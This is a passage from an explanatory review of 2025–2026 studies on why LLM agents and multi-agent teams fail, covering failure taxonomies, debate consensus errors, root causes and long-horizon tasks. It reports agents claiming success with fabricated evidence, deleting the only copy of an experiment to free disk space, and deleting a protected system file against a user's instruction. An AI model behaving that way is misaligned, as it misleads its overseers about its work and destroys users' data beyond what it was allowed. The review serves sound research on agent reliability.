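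The improved ChatDev still failed on 19 of the 32 tasks. These included a request for a body mass index calculator, and most were for programs with many examples online. Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign that teams need a more thorough redesign. It is equally possible that GPT-4o couldn't write or check many of these programs however the agents were arranged, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The AG2 results also show that the effect of a design depends on the model. A new structure with separate agents for reasoning, coding and checking added 4.6 points with GPT-4o, but its gain of less than one point with GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

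Other figures in the same study show how much the model matters. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion parameters, and the older CodeLlama, which has 7 billion. Adding up their counts gives the following averages:

| Failure labels per run | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen cut the number of failure labels by a factor of 2.7 in both teams, while replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT cut it by a factor of 1.4 with both models. CodeLlama and Qwen are very unequal, so the gap between them is larger than a developer would usually face. But the choice of model also affected the failures that MAST classifies under system design. With MetaGPT's design held fixed, GPT-4o had 39% fewer of these failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The category name therefore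 doesn't reliably identify the cause, and Cemri and colleagues accept that a team may fail to follow its task specification because of the model's limits.

Another problem with the MAST percentages is that they would look much the same whether or not the model was the main cause of failure. Cemri and colleagues concentrated on failures that a better design could reduce, so none of the 14 modes covers missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. When an agent gets a sum wrong because it can't do the mathematics, the judge has to label whatever else it sees, such as the failure to check the answer. The ChatDev changes, the AG2 tests and *CooperBench* are better evidence, but they support the narrower conclusion that poor design causes some failures that the same model can avoid with a better design.

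### Groups that agree on a wrong answer

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams that mostly just discuss a question. In a typical debate, three, five or seven agents first answer independently. They then read each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and may change their minds. The debate ends when they agree or after five rounds. If they still disagree at that point, a moderator usually picks the answer. The questions cover medicine, finance, ethics and general knowledge, and some tasks involve writing code.

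Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models and analysed the 3,211 wrong outcomes that came after more than one round. Language models built most of the taxonomy and assigned the labels. On a sample of 200 debates, the labels matched those of human annotators well, with an F1 score of 0.91 for the six main categories. Each share below is the percentage of failed debates with that label. A debate can have several labels, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. The last two columns come from a separate comparison with 500 successful debates, which excludes coding tasks.

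| Category | What it covers | All failed debates | Failed, in comparison | Successful, in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The group doesn't repair an error, or loses a correction | 94.9% | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus | The group agrees too early, drifts or keeps switching answers | 83.4% | 93% | 51% |
| Coordination | Roles, turn-taking or the moderator cause or worsen the failure | 53.0% | 53% | 14% |
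| Tools and evidence | Agents don't find, share or correctly use evidence | 44.5% | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning | An agent misunderstands the question or draws a bad inference | 43.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | Agents don't exchange or challenge arguments effectively | 14.2% | 18% | 35% |

Pitre and colleagues conclude that groups fail mainly because they don't recover from mistakes. Successful groups made reasoning errors just as often as failed ones, but they were much less likely to keep a wrong interpretation of the question after a member had offered a better one (8% versus 60%).

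Some of this contrast comes from the method. A group that makes an error and ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition, so a figure near 95% is unsurprising. The labelling prompts also differed. The prompt for failed debates presupposed that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for successful debates asked for any errors without revealing the outcome. This difference may explain why communication errors look more common in successful debates.

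The record of how answers changed is more informative, because it doesn't depend on these labels. Across the six sets of questions that didn't involve coding, debate corrected many more answers than it spoiled. The first majority answer was wrong in 61% of debates, and a third of those groups went on to find the right answer. When the first majority answer was right, only about 9% of groups abandoned it.

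The same rates imply that about 92% of the debates that ended wrong had started with a wrong majority, and that at most about 39% of them had any agent that started with the right answer. So in most failed debates the group had no correct first answer to ignore, and it could have recovered only if an agent had worked out or looked up the right answer during the debate.

When only a minority of agents had the right answer, they usually lost the debate. Correct minorities lost in 13.5% of all debates and won in 5.8%. They did worse in larger groups, where moving from three agents to seven raised the share of debates they lost from 11.4% to 17.7% and cut the share they won from 7.9% to 2.5%. The agents' stated confidence was little help in deciding which of them to believe. It rose as a debate went on, and it rose more in debates that ended with the wrong answer.

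Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the system at a time and compared results on the same questions. Giving the agents access to evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven, assigning roles and adding a supervisor each made no significant difference to the overall failure rate, although the supervisor did stop groups from switching back and forth between answers. In these debates, access to evidence mattered far more than how the agents were organised. These results may not apply to teams that write software or share files, where agents depend on each other's work and don't all answer the same question.

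### Failure lists made for one team

Some of the researchers behind MAST have since moved away from a single fixed list. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, present AdaMAST, a program that reads the trajectories of one particular system and writes a failure taxonomy for it. AdaMAST works as follows:

1. Language models read a sample of trajectories and identify the kind of task, the roles in the team and any problems that keep coming up.
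2. They propose named failures of three types: faults in the system as a whole, faults in a particular role and faults specific to the subject matter.
3. They merge duplicates and remove any failure for which the trajectories contain no evidence.
4. Four LLM annotators apply the list to new trajectories. If their average kappa falls below 0.75, the program revises the list and tries again.

The third type, subject-specific failures, is missing from MAST. One example is using a greedy method, which takes the best-looking option at each step, on a programming problem that requires planning the whole sequence. Another is a physics derivation whose numbers are consistent but which breaks a physical law. Both seem to reflect a lack of knowledge or skill. In one long experiment on olympiad problems, subject-specific failures made up 32% of the labels at first and 25.5% later, after the system had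 gained extra instructions and checks for that kind of problem. This is only one system, but the result suggests that a list without subject-specific failures misses many of the failures that occur.

The lists of failures for six subject areas had little in common. On average, two lists shared only 14% of the entries that appeared in either. When the researchers mapped the entries onto broader families of failure, the overlap rose to 50%. Teams in different fields therefore share many general weaknesses, but their specific errors depend on the task, tools and roles.

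Agreement among four language models doesn't show that a list is right, because the models may all make the same mistakes. In the AdaMAST study, Cemri and colleagues therefore compared their list with human judgement on 117 trajectories that four software engineers had already labelled. With the same judges and prompts, labels based on AdaMAST's list agreed with the engineers' broad labels at a kappa of 0.682, compared with 0.516 for the list that other researchers had written by hand for those trajectories.

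The study also adds to the evidence that a system's design causes some of its failures. The researchers had a search program repeatedly rewrite an agent system using AdaMAST's diagnoses of its failures, without changing the model. Success on 132 new programming problems rose from 20.8% to 32.7%, compared with 26.0% when the search program used its usual written feedback instead. About two thirds of the problems remained unsolved. The rewriting could also add advice about the subject to the prompts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of organising the team better from the effect of supplying knowledge that its model lacks.

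The older MAST list still has some practical value. A single coding agent running GPT-5 solved 25 of 50 software tasks without checking its work against a list of failure modes, 34 when it used MAST's 14 modes, and 35 when it used AdaMAST's list. This also supports the view that most MAST modes are not specific to teams.

### Teams with newer models

Nearly all the MAST trajectories come from GPT-4o and models of its generation or older, so MAST's percentages describe teams as they were in 2025. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide newer figures in *Repair or Resample?*. They ran AG2, Magentic-One and CrewAI, a third framework for building teams, on 200 web tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. People labelled every failure using four categories adapted from MAST.

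| Category | Present in failed runs | Main problem in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, action and outcome don't match | 87% | 26% |
| Breaks a constraint of the task | 82% | 23% |
| Leaves an obstacle or missing information unresolved | 54% | 38% |
| Repeats itself or makes no progress | 54% | 13% |

Each failed run had 2.8 of these problems on average, and their ranking depends on whether one counts every problem or only the main one. Repetition and not knowing when to stop together made up 28% of the MAST labels, but repetition was the main problem in only 13% of the failed runs Luan and colleagues studied. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Luan and colleagues have no category for verification, use a different kind of task and count differently. Their annotators also agreed least on repetition, with a kappa of 0.37.

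Luan and colleagues then ran the failed tasks again from the beginning. Only 68% of the new attempts reproduced the original failure, even though the model, the team and the task were unchanged. Three new attempts produced a success in only 6.9% of the cases, so most of the others failed in a different way. Of 54 runs that had succeeded, 39 failed at least once when repeated three times. A single trajectory therefore shows one of several ways a team can fail at a task, and a change that seems to fix a failure may only have coincided with a luckier run.

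To reduce the role of luck, they replayed each failed run up to a suspicious step and gave the team a specific instruction there. With this instruction, 20% of the runs succeeded, compared with 3.7% when they intervened at a random step without a diagnosis. This suggests that the suspicious step was often part of the cause. But 80% of the runs still failed, either because the diagnosis was wrong or because correcting one problem wasn't enough.

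The most capable models still coordinate poorly in some settings. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had files the others couldn't see, so no agent could complete the task alone. This makes coordination harder than in ChatDev, where all the agents work for the same customer.

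The agent in charge could look up the others in a directory, but it often contacted nobody. Whether it contacted another agent depended mainly on whether the task description named the documents that agent held. In one legal task, the agent in charge wrote that it hadn't reviewed an expert report because it was "not provided", but another agent in the directory had the report and would have shared it if asked. Agents in charge also routinely submitted their work before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

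Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one case, an agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. The other agents accepted this, and no agent tried again.

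## Do agents fail because they lack ability or because they misuse what they know?

An engineer can switch to a stronger model or supply the missing knowledge if an agent lacks a skill, but a better check might be enough if the agent had the information it needed and overlooked it. Zhao and colleagues, whose study includes the shared-folder run, attribute 57.9% of the failed runs they studied to information that the agent ignored, forgot or misread, and 32.8% to missing knowledge or skill. Later experiments suggest that these two causes are harder to separate than they appear from these percentages.

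### When a run goes wrong

The study compares seven models in three scaffolds (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2) on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. It appeared in July 2026, but the models date from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Coder and Devstral 2. They passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and scaffold. Newer models do much better. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) measured a 75% success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on a later version of the benchmark.

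For each of the 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues marked up to three steps:

| Step | Meaning | Median position |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that, in hindsight, determined that the run would fail | Step 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent never recovered | About step 12 |
| First observable sign | The first visible evidence that something was wrong, such as an error message | About step 16 |

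The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between the decisive error and lock-in within each run and found a median of one step. The medians in the table are five steps apart, but the difference between two medians need not equal the median gap. In 39% of the failed runs, the decisive error and lock-in happened at the same step, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

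The run "git-workflow-hack" shows how long an error can stay hidden. GPT-5, working in Terminus2, had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks.

1. At step 2 the agent searched for the repository and tried to move into it with the command `cd`. It got no output and assumed that it was now in the right folder. This was the decisive error.
2. At step 6 it tried to set up a Git branch and started building the site in `/app`, outside the repository. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in here.
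3. From step 7 to step 22 it wrote every page in the wrong folder without an error message.
4. At step 23 it ran `git add -A` to record its work, and Git replied that this was not a repository.

The lack of output at step 2 was weak evidence, because `cd` normally prints nothing when it succeeds. If the search found no repository, the agent's command would have become `cd .`, which stays in the same folder and also prints nothing. Displaying the current folder would have exposed the problem.

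The run counts as locked in at step 6 because the agent never recovered, not because recovery was impossible. After step 23, the agent could still have looked for the repository and moved the pages into it.

### Nine root causes

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors into nine types.

| Category | Type | What happened | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | The agent acted on an assumption it hadn't checked | 30.7% |
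| | Specification neglect | It ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | It misinterpreted a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | It carried on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | It acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | It lacked knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% |
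| | Capability limitation | It chose a reasonable strategy but couldn't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Something outside the agent prevented success | 8.8% |
| | Other | None of the other types fit | 0.6% |

The epistemic category includes failing to find things out as well as misusing what the agent knows. Neglected requirements, misread output and ignored signals make up 23.4% of the failures, and all involve information the agent already had. False premises and premature actions make up another 34.4%, and many of these involve something the agent could have found out but hadn't, such as which folder it was in.

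*ACCORD* (2026) separates these two situations in small samples of failures by GPT-5-mini. The agent had acted before getting the information it needed in 8 of 30 failures on simulated household tasks and 11 of 30 on tasks in AppWorld's everyday apps. In a typical case, the agent found the right note or document but didn't open it, and wrote a program for the format it assumed the contents had.

The epistemic share also varied with the system, from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2. Claude's share was only 57% in OpenHands. Each figure comes from roughly 50 to 70 failed runs, so some of the variation is chance. But Claude had the same knowledge in both scaffolds, which suggests that the mix of causes depends partly on how the scaffold presents the work.

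### What agents do after lock-in

After lock-in, most agents kept working. The table sorts failed runs by what the agent spent most of its remaining steps doing.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
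| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents spent the most steps repairing the wrong problem. They detected that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, which looks at least as much like limited skill as carelessness. Fabrication occurred in 26% of the failed runs, including runs where the agent mostly did something else. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

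In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful attempts. Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible error signal (74% and 72%). But among the runs with a signal, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that acting on error signals matters more than receiving them, but their comparison of successful and failed runs exaggerates the difference. It counts only responses made before a run locks in. Successful runs never lock in, so any of their responses can count, but the typical failed run produced its first visible sign of error after lock-in.

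### Noticing a mistake is not enough

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at recovery. It covers 2,518 runs: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software repairs and 102 on bioinformatics analyses. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run, meaning the earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence then available and led away from a solution. Two annotators agreed on its location with a kappa of 0.73. The study isn't fully independent of Zhao and colleagues' work, because both use runs from CodeTracer, a public collection.

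Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. An LLM judge read the agents' reasoning and found that in 38.5% of these runs they never acknowledged the mistake.

Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. About two thirds of the faulty actions followed from an earlier error. In terminal tasks, 58% of the steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 5% of the steps after a correct one. Many bad commands result from an earlier false belief or poor plan, so a simple count of mistakes exaggerates how much trouble agents have with commands themselves.

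Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended heavily on the type of work. In software repair, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of those tasks. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software projects often come with tests that reveal an error and confirm when it is fixed.

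Within each type of work, agents were about as likely to recover from a mistake whether or not they noticed it. On terminal tasks, they recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed the mistake and 16% of those where they didn't. In software repair, the two rates were equal. Many agents evidently knew they had made a mistake and still couldn't correct it.

Rahman and colleagues also found that about 43% of the failed runs deteriorated through several weak decisions, with no single turning point. Zhao and colleagues assigned one decisive error to every failed run, so some of their labels may mark only one of many poor decisions.

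Unchecked assumptions can cause harm even when a run passes. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then completed its task. Depending on the judge, 3 to 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible destructive action. Studying only failed runs would miss all of these cases.

### Is checking an assumption an ability?

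Zhao and colleagues decide whether an error is epistemic by asking whether the needed information was available. Annotators can apply this test, but it doesn't show whether a more capable agent would have avoided the error. A chess player can see the whole board and still miss a winning move, and most people would call that a lack of skill. An agent similarly needs skill to recognise which of its many assumptions needs checking.

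*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested this by giving agents the original reports for software bugs that had already been fixed. The agent needed only to try to reproduce the bug, see that it was gone and leave the code alone. All four models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed the correct code in 60% to 90% of their runs. The request may have encouraged this, since a bug report implies that there is something to fix, but the agents could have found out that the bug was already fixed.

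Models also often miss these errors in another agent's work. Zhao and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of runs and asked whether each run had already locked in. It identified 18.2% of the locked-in runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models complete runs and asked them to find the first mistake. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of the failed software-repair runs and 32.3% of the failed terminal runs. If a model given the complete run usually can't find the error, annotators who call it avoidable are relying partly on hindsight.

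Models can be trained to locate mistakes in an agent's run. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on labelled runs, and it located mistakes better than the much larger general-purpose models. They then used Scout to choose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, which raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. Success rose because Scout could often identify the good attempts, even though the agents' own ability to do the work hadn't changed.

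Whether an agent acts on a correct judgment also depends on the model. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether a model recognises that it needs an external tool with whether it calls the tool. The researchers took the share of cases where the model judged the need correctly but didn't call the tool, then subtracted the share where it misjudged the need but called the tool. The difference was 42.6 percentage points for a standard version of Qwen3-235B and 2.0 points for a version trained to reason before answering. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, the standard version's failures would count as misuse of available information, but the reasoning version largely avoided them.

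*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) studies a longer task in which an agent orders stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden factors, such as demand, port congestion and a supplier's health, can go wrong, and the agent sees only their symptoms. Each week it must write down what it believes is happening before it places an order, so its diagnosis can be scored separately from its decisions.

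To score the decisions, Deb and Krishnan compared the agent's total cost with two reference costs:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{reference}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{simple}}$ is the cost of a fixed ordering rule that ignores the symptoms. $C_{\text{reference}}$ is the average cost of a program that sees the same symptoms as the agent and responds to them using exact probabilities. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the simple rule, and 1 means it matched the program.

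| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four models recognised most of the problems, usually within a week, but two of them spent more than a rule that detected none. In one run, DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It then paid for air freight, fixed its shipping rate for four weeks and ordered 80 more units, although it already had 117 in transit and sold about 20 a week. In another run, Claude recognised that the port was congested but did not order more because 104 units were already in transit, even though the congestion was delaying them. Its shelves were then empty for four weeks. Its skill score for that run was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26.

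Deb and Krishnan conclude that the agents' main difficulty is turning a correct belief into the right response. This could itself reflect a lack of ability, because working out how much to order during a disruption takes skill. The reference program also knew the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a general description. "Knew but did not act" fairly describes these runs, but they don't show that the agents could have acted well.

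### The same model on the same task

Repeated runs can help test whether an agent lacks ability without anyone having to interpret its trajectory. If a model sometimes solves a task, its failures on that task can't be due to a complete lack of ability. A single pass rate doesn't show how many tasks are like this. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that attempts ten tasks four times each and passes 24 of the 40 attempts. It might solve six tasks every time and never solve the other four, or it might solve nine tasks some of the time and none reliably.

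*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) applies this idea to Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in programs such as Google Calendar, Notion and Kubernetes. Each of 22 models attempted every task three times. Lee calls a model's three attempts at one task a unit and divides the units into three groups. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Group | Successes in three runs | Units | Share of units | Failed runs |
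|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-succeed | 3 | 286 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 or 2 | 515 | 22.5% | 782 |
| Always-fail | 0 | 1,485 | 65.0% | 4,455 |

Lee argues that many failures come from unreliability rather than missing capability. The mixed units, where a model succeeded on some of its three attempts at a task and failed on others, support this, but they contain only 782 of the 5,237 failed runs (15%). In the units that contain the other 85%, the model failed all three attempts, so there is no evidence from those attempts that it could do the task.

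However, three attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a task. A model that solves a task one time in five will fail three times in a row with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%. The 15% is therefore best read as a minimum for failures on tasks the model could sometimes solve.

Stronger models have a larger share of their failures on tasks they solved at least once. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best performer in Lee's data, failed 183 runs, of which 45 (25%) were on such tasks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest, the figure was about 4%. Agarwal and Jain found the same pattern more recently when they ran three GPT-5.6 models twice on each of 87 terminal tasks.

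| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs on tasks solved in the other attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70 | 16 (23%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62 | 16 (26%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 19 (44%) |

The strongest model attempted each task twice, and nearly half of its failures were on tasks it solved in the other attempt. As models improve, lack of ability seems to explain a smaller share of their failures.

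When an agent solves a task in some runs but not others, the result shows that success was possible but doesn't explain the failures. One success in three might be a lucky guess, or conditions might have been worse in the failed runs. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made up to 60% of tool calls return server errors or respond slowly. The share of tasks that models solved at least once in three runs barely changed, while the share they solved all three times fell sharply.

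Lee proposes that failing agents drift away from the tools that successful runs typically use. In one pair of runs, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub from a data file. Both runs made the same choices for five steps, but at step 6 the failing run fetched a web page. It then made another 32 unusual calls and never wrote the required file. In groups that contained both successful and failed runs, the successful runs had slightly more tools in common with the typical solution than the failed runs did, a difference of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

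This difference became clear only about three quarters of the way through the runs, whereas Zhao and colleagues place the typical decisive error much earlier. The two findings are compatible because Lee compares only which tools the agents used. An agent that builds a website in the wrong folder may use the right tools at first and turn to unusual ones only after the task has gone wrong. Some of the drift could therefore be a symptom of failure.

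Failing a task on every run doesn't prove that an agent lacks the ability to solve it. Mehta ran four models five times on each of 50 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs. GPT-5 failed 19 of the tasks on all five runs, and those tasks account for 68% of its failed runs. In one task, a program converted a table column to the wrong type, and the correct repair was to remove four lines. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead kept the conversion and added a warning. They submitted a repair in all ten runs, and none passed.

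The repair only required removing four lines, which is well within both models' ability. They failed because they settled on the same wrong interpretation of the report each time. The test can't show whether they misread a clear report or chose a reasonable reading of an unclear one.

### Do reminders to check help?

Agents don't seem to fail simply because they neglect to check their work, since reminders barely changed their success rates. When Mehta told agents to state their understanding of the bug before editing any code, Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. With an instruction to write a failing test first, GPT-5 succeeded 44.0% of the time.

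One reason agents fail may be that they often check their work but test the wrong thing. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), a study of recent models including Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.3, examined every unsuccessful run. In 75.3% of them, the agent left out a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a substitute, such as a helper function. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate for successful runs, since agents may skip the same checks when their code happens to work.

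In a clear example from Agarwal and Jain, an agent had to write a server program and leave it running. It wrote the program, started it and confirmed that it answered requests, then ended its turn. The server was tied to the agent's command-line session and shut down when that session closed, so the benchmark's checker found nothing running. The agent hadn't tested whether the server would keep running after the session ended.

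They then tested whether specific instructions could prevent such failures. They wrote short instructions for situations that had led to earlier failures, and the scaffold delivered each one when the agent reached such a situation. The instruction for the server was to restart it in a separate session and test it again with a later command. At the same moments, a comparison group received general advice to review its work. Two other groups received a general instruction to verify or reconsider before finishing. Each group made 28 attempts with GPT-5.6 Terra, two on each of 14 tasks.

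| Help given | Successful attempts | Took the recommended step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 28 (39%) | 11 of 24 |
| Specific instructions | 17 of 28 (61%) | 22 of 24 |
| General advice at the same moments | 10 of 28 (36%) | 13 of 24 |
| "Verify" before finishing | 11 of 28 (39%) | 14 of 24 |
| "Reconsider" before finishing | 12 of 28 (43%) | 12 of 24 |

The last column leaves out four attempts per group that the researchers couldn't score automatically. The experiment is small. Specific instructions beat general advice given at the same moments by 25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 46 points. Agarwal and Jain co-founded the company that develops the software used to deliver the instructions.

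They interpret the result as better use of abilities the model already had. This is partly right, since the agents took the recommended step in about half the scored attempts without help. But the specific instructions also gave the agent knowledge of which risk to look for and how to deal with it. General reminders, which left the agent to work this out for itself, made little or no difference.

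Only 12 of the 22 attempts that included the recommended step passed. In one task, the agent had to write a program that behaved the same as an existing one. When instructed, the agent compared the two programs' outputs, as it should, but it still couldn't write a matching program in either attempt. The agents in every other group also failed both attempts.

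## How do agents lose track of long tasks?

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete only about 37% of 100-step tasks, provided that a single wrong step ruins the task and that the steps are independent. If $p$ is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of getting $t$ steps right in a row is $p^t$, and $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.37. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps $H_s$ that an agent can complete with probability $s$:

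$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a single-step test can therefore make an agent useful for tasks ten times as long.

Real runs don't follow this formula closely, because agents often recover from errors and because errors cluster. In Rahman and colleagues' terminal tasks, a wrong step was usually followed by another. Clustering doesn't necessarily lower the success rate, since the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs. But a long chain of errors is harder to undo than a single error, and an agent's accuracy may also fall as the run goes on.

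### Making the same task longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called HORIZON to measure how task length affects agents. The paper measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon, the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of 8. Counting the steps an agent takes is a poor way to measure length, because an agent that keeps fumbling a simple task may take 50.

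They lengthen tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that no solution can skip, such as a permission check before a change to a file. Breadth extension joins $k$ separate tasks into one, which gives an intrinsic horizon of

$$H^* = \sum_{i=1}^{k} H^*_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $H^*_i$ is the intrinsic horizon of each original task, and $\varepsilon$ covers the extra actions needed to switch between tasks and check that work on one hasn't disturbed another.

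In the study, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet failed 1,995 of 3,132 runs on web, operating-system, database and robot-arm tasks. (One chart caption names the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.) Success dropped steeply after a few extensions in all four kinds of task. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. If the first extension had only added a second task of equal difficulty, and errors were independent, the success rate would have been about 86%.

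Longer tasks can also bring new requirements. In one failed plan, the robot arm grasped a cube and then reached for a second without putting the first down, a mistake that can't happen in a task with only one cube.

### What the seven categories show

An LLM judge sorted the HORIZON failures into seven categories:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Environment | A page, system or object changes or doesn't respond, and the agent fails to deal with it |
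| Instruction | The request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it |
| False assumption | The agent relies on something it hasn't checked |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or puts them in the wrong order |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying an earlier instruction or fact |
| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an early mistake |
| Memory limitation | Information the agent needs no longer fits in what it can read or retrieve |

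The mix depended heavily on the kind of work. The counts of failed runs below are calculated from the published success rates.

| Work | Failed runs | Planning errors | Next largest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instruction 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limitation 15.1% |
| Web | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limitation 6.2% |
| Robot arm | 78 | 94.9% | None above about 5% |
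| Database | 53 | 79.3% | False assumption 7.5% |

The robot tasks are a poor test of lost context because the agent writes its whole plan before the arm moves. It has no earlier steps to forget and no chance to recover from mistakes, so nearly every failure on these tasks will look like a planning error.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning errors and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. They report success rates by task length but don't break down their seven failure categories that way, so their figures don't show whether the mix of failures changes. Overall, planning errors were a major category, making up 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's.

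Catastrophic forgetting looks rare in the same data. Together with memory limitation and false assumptions, it accounts for 20.8% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 6.6% of Claude's. Subtracting memory limitation leaves at most 2.5% for forgetting in GPT-5-mini and 4.4% in Claude. Another chart in the study puts the three categories at 27.5% of all failures, which can't be an average of the two models because it is higher than either model's share.

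Two experts who labelled the same 40 failures reached an agreement of 0.61 (kappa), while the judge and one human annotator reached 0.84. The judge evidently applied the categories much as that annotator did, but another expert might have divided the failures differently.

### Four ways to lose track

"Lost context" can mean at least four things. Wang, Bai and colleagues give examples of the first three below, although they wrote some of their web examples as short scenarios based on known failures. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows the fourth.

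- **Information drops out of the input.** An agent scrolls through a long list of contributors to a software project. By the time it reaches the end, the figures for the earlier contributors no longer fit in its context window.
- **Information is present but unused.** An agent adds a laundry detergent to a wish list and notes that it has done so. It then looks up the total of a cancelled order, $365.42, and immediately sets out to add a detergent to the wish list.
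- **The agent forgets a constraint.** A user tells an agent not to modify sensitive system files. The agent later runs a script that deletes one of them, `/root/.bashrc`, although the instruction is still in its context.
- **Later steps build on an early mistake.** An agent has to find where "The Chair" was filmed in Pennsylvania. At step 3 it opens the page for a 2007 film of that name instead of the TV show, and it spends the rest of the run following the wrong lead.

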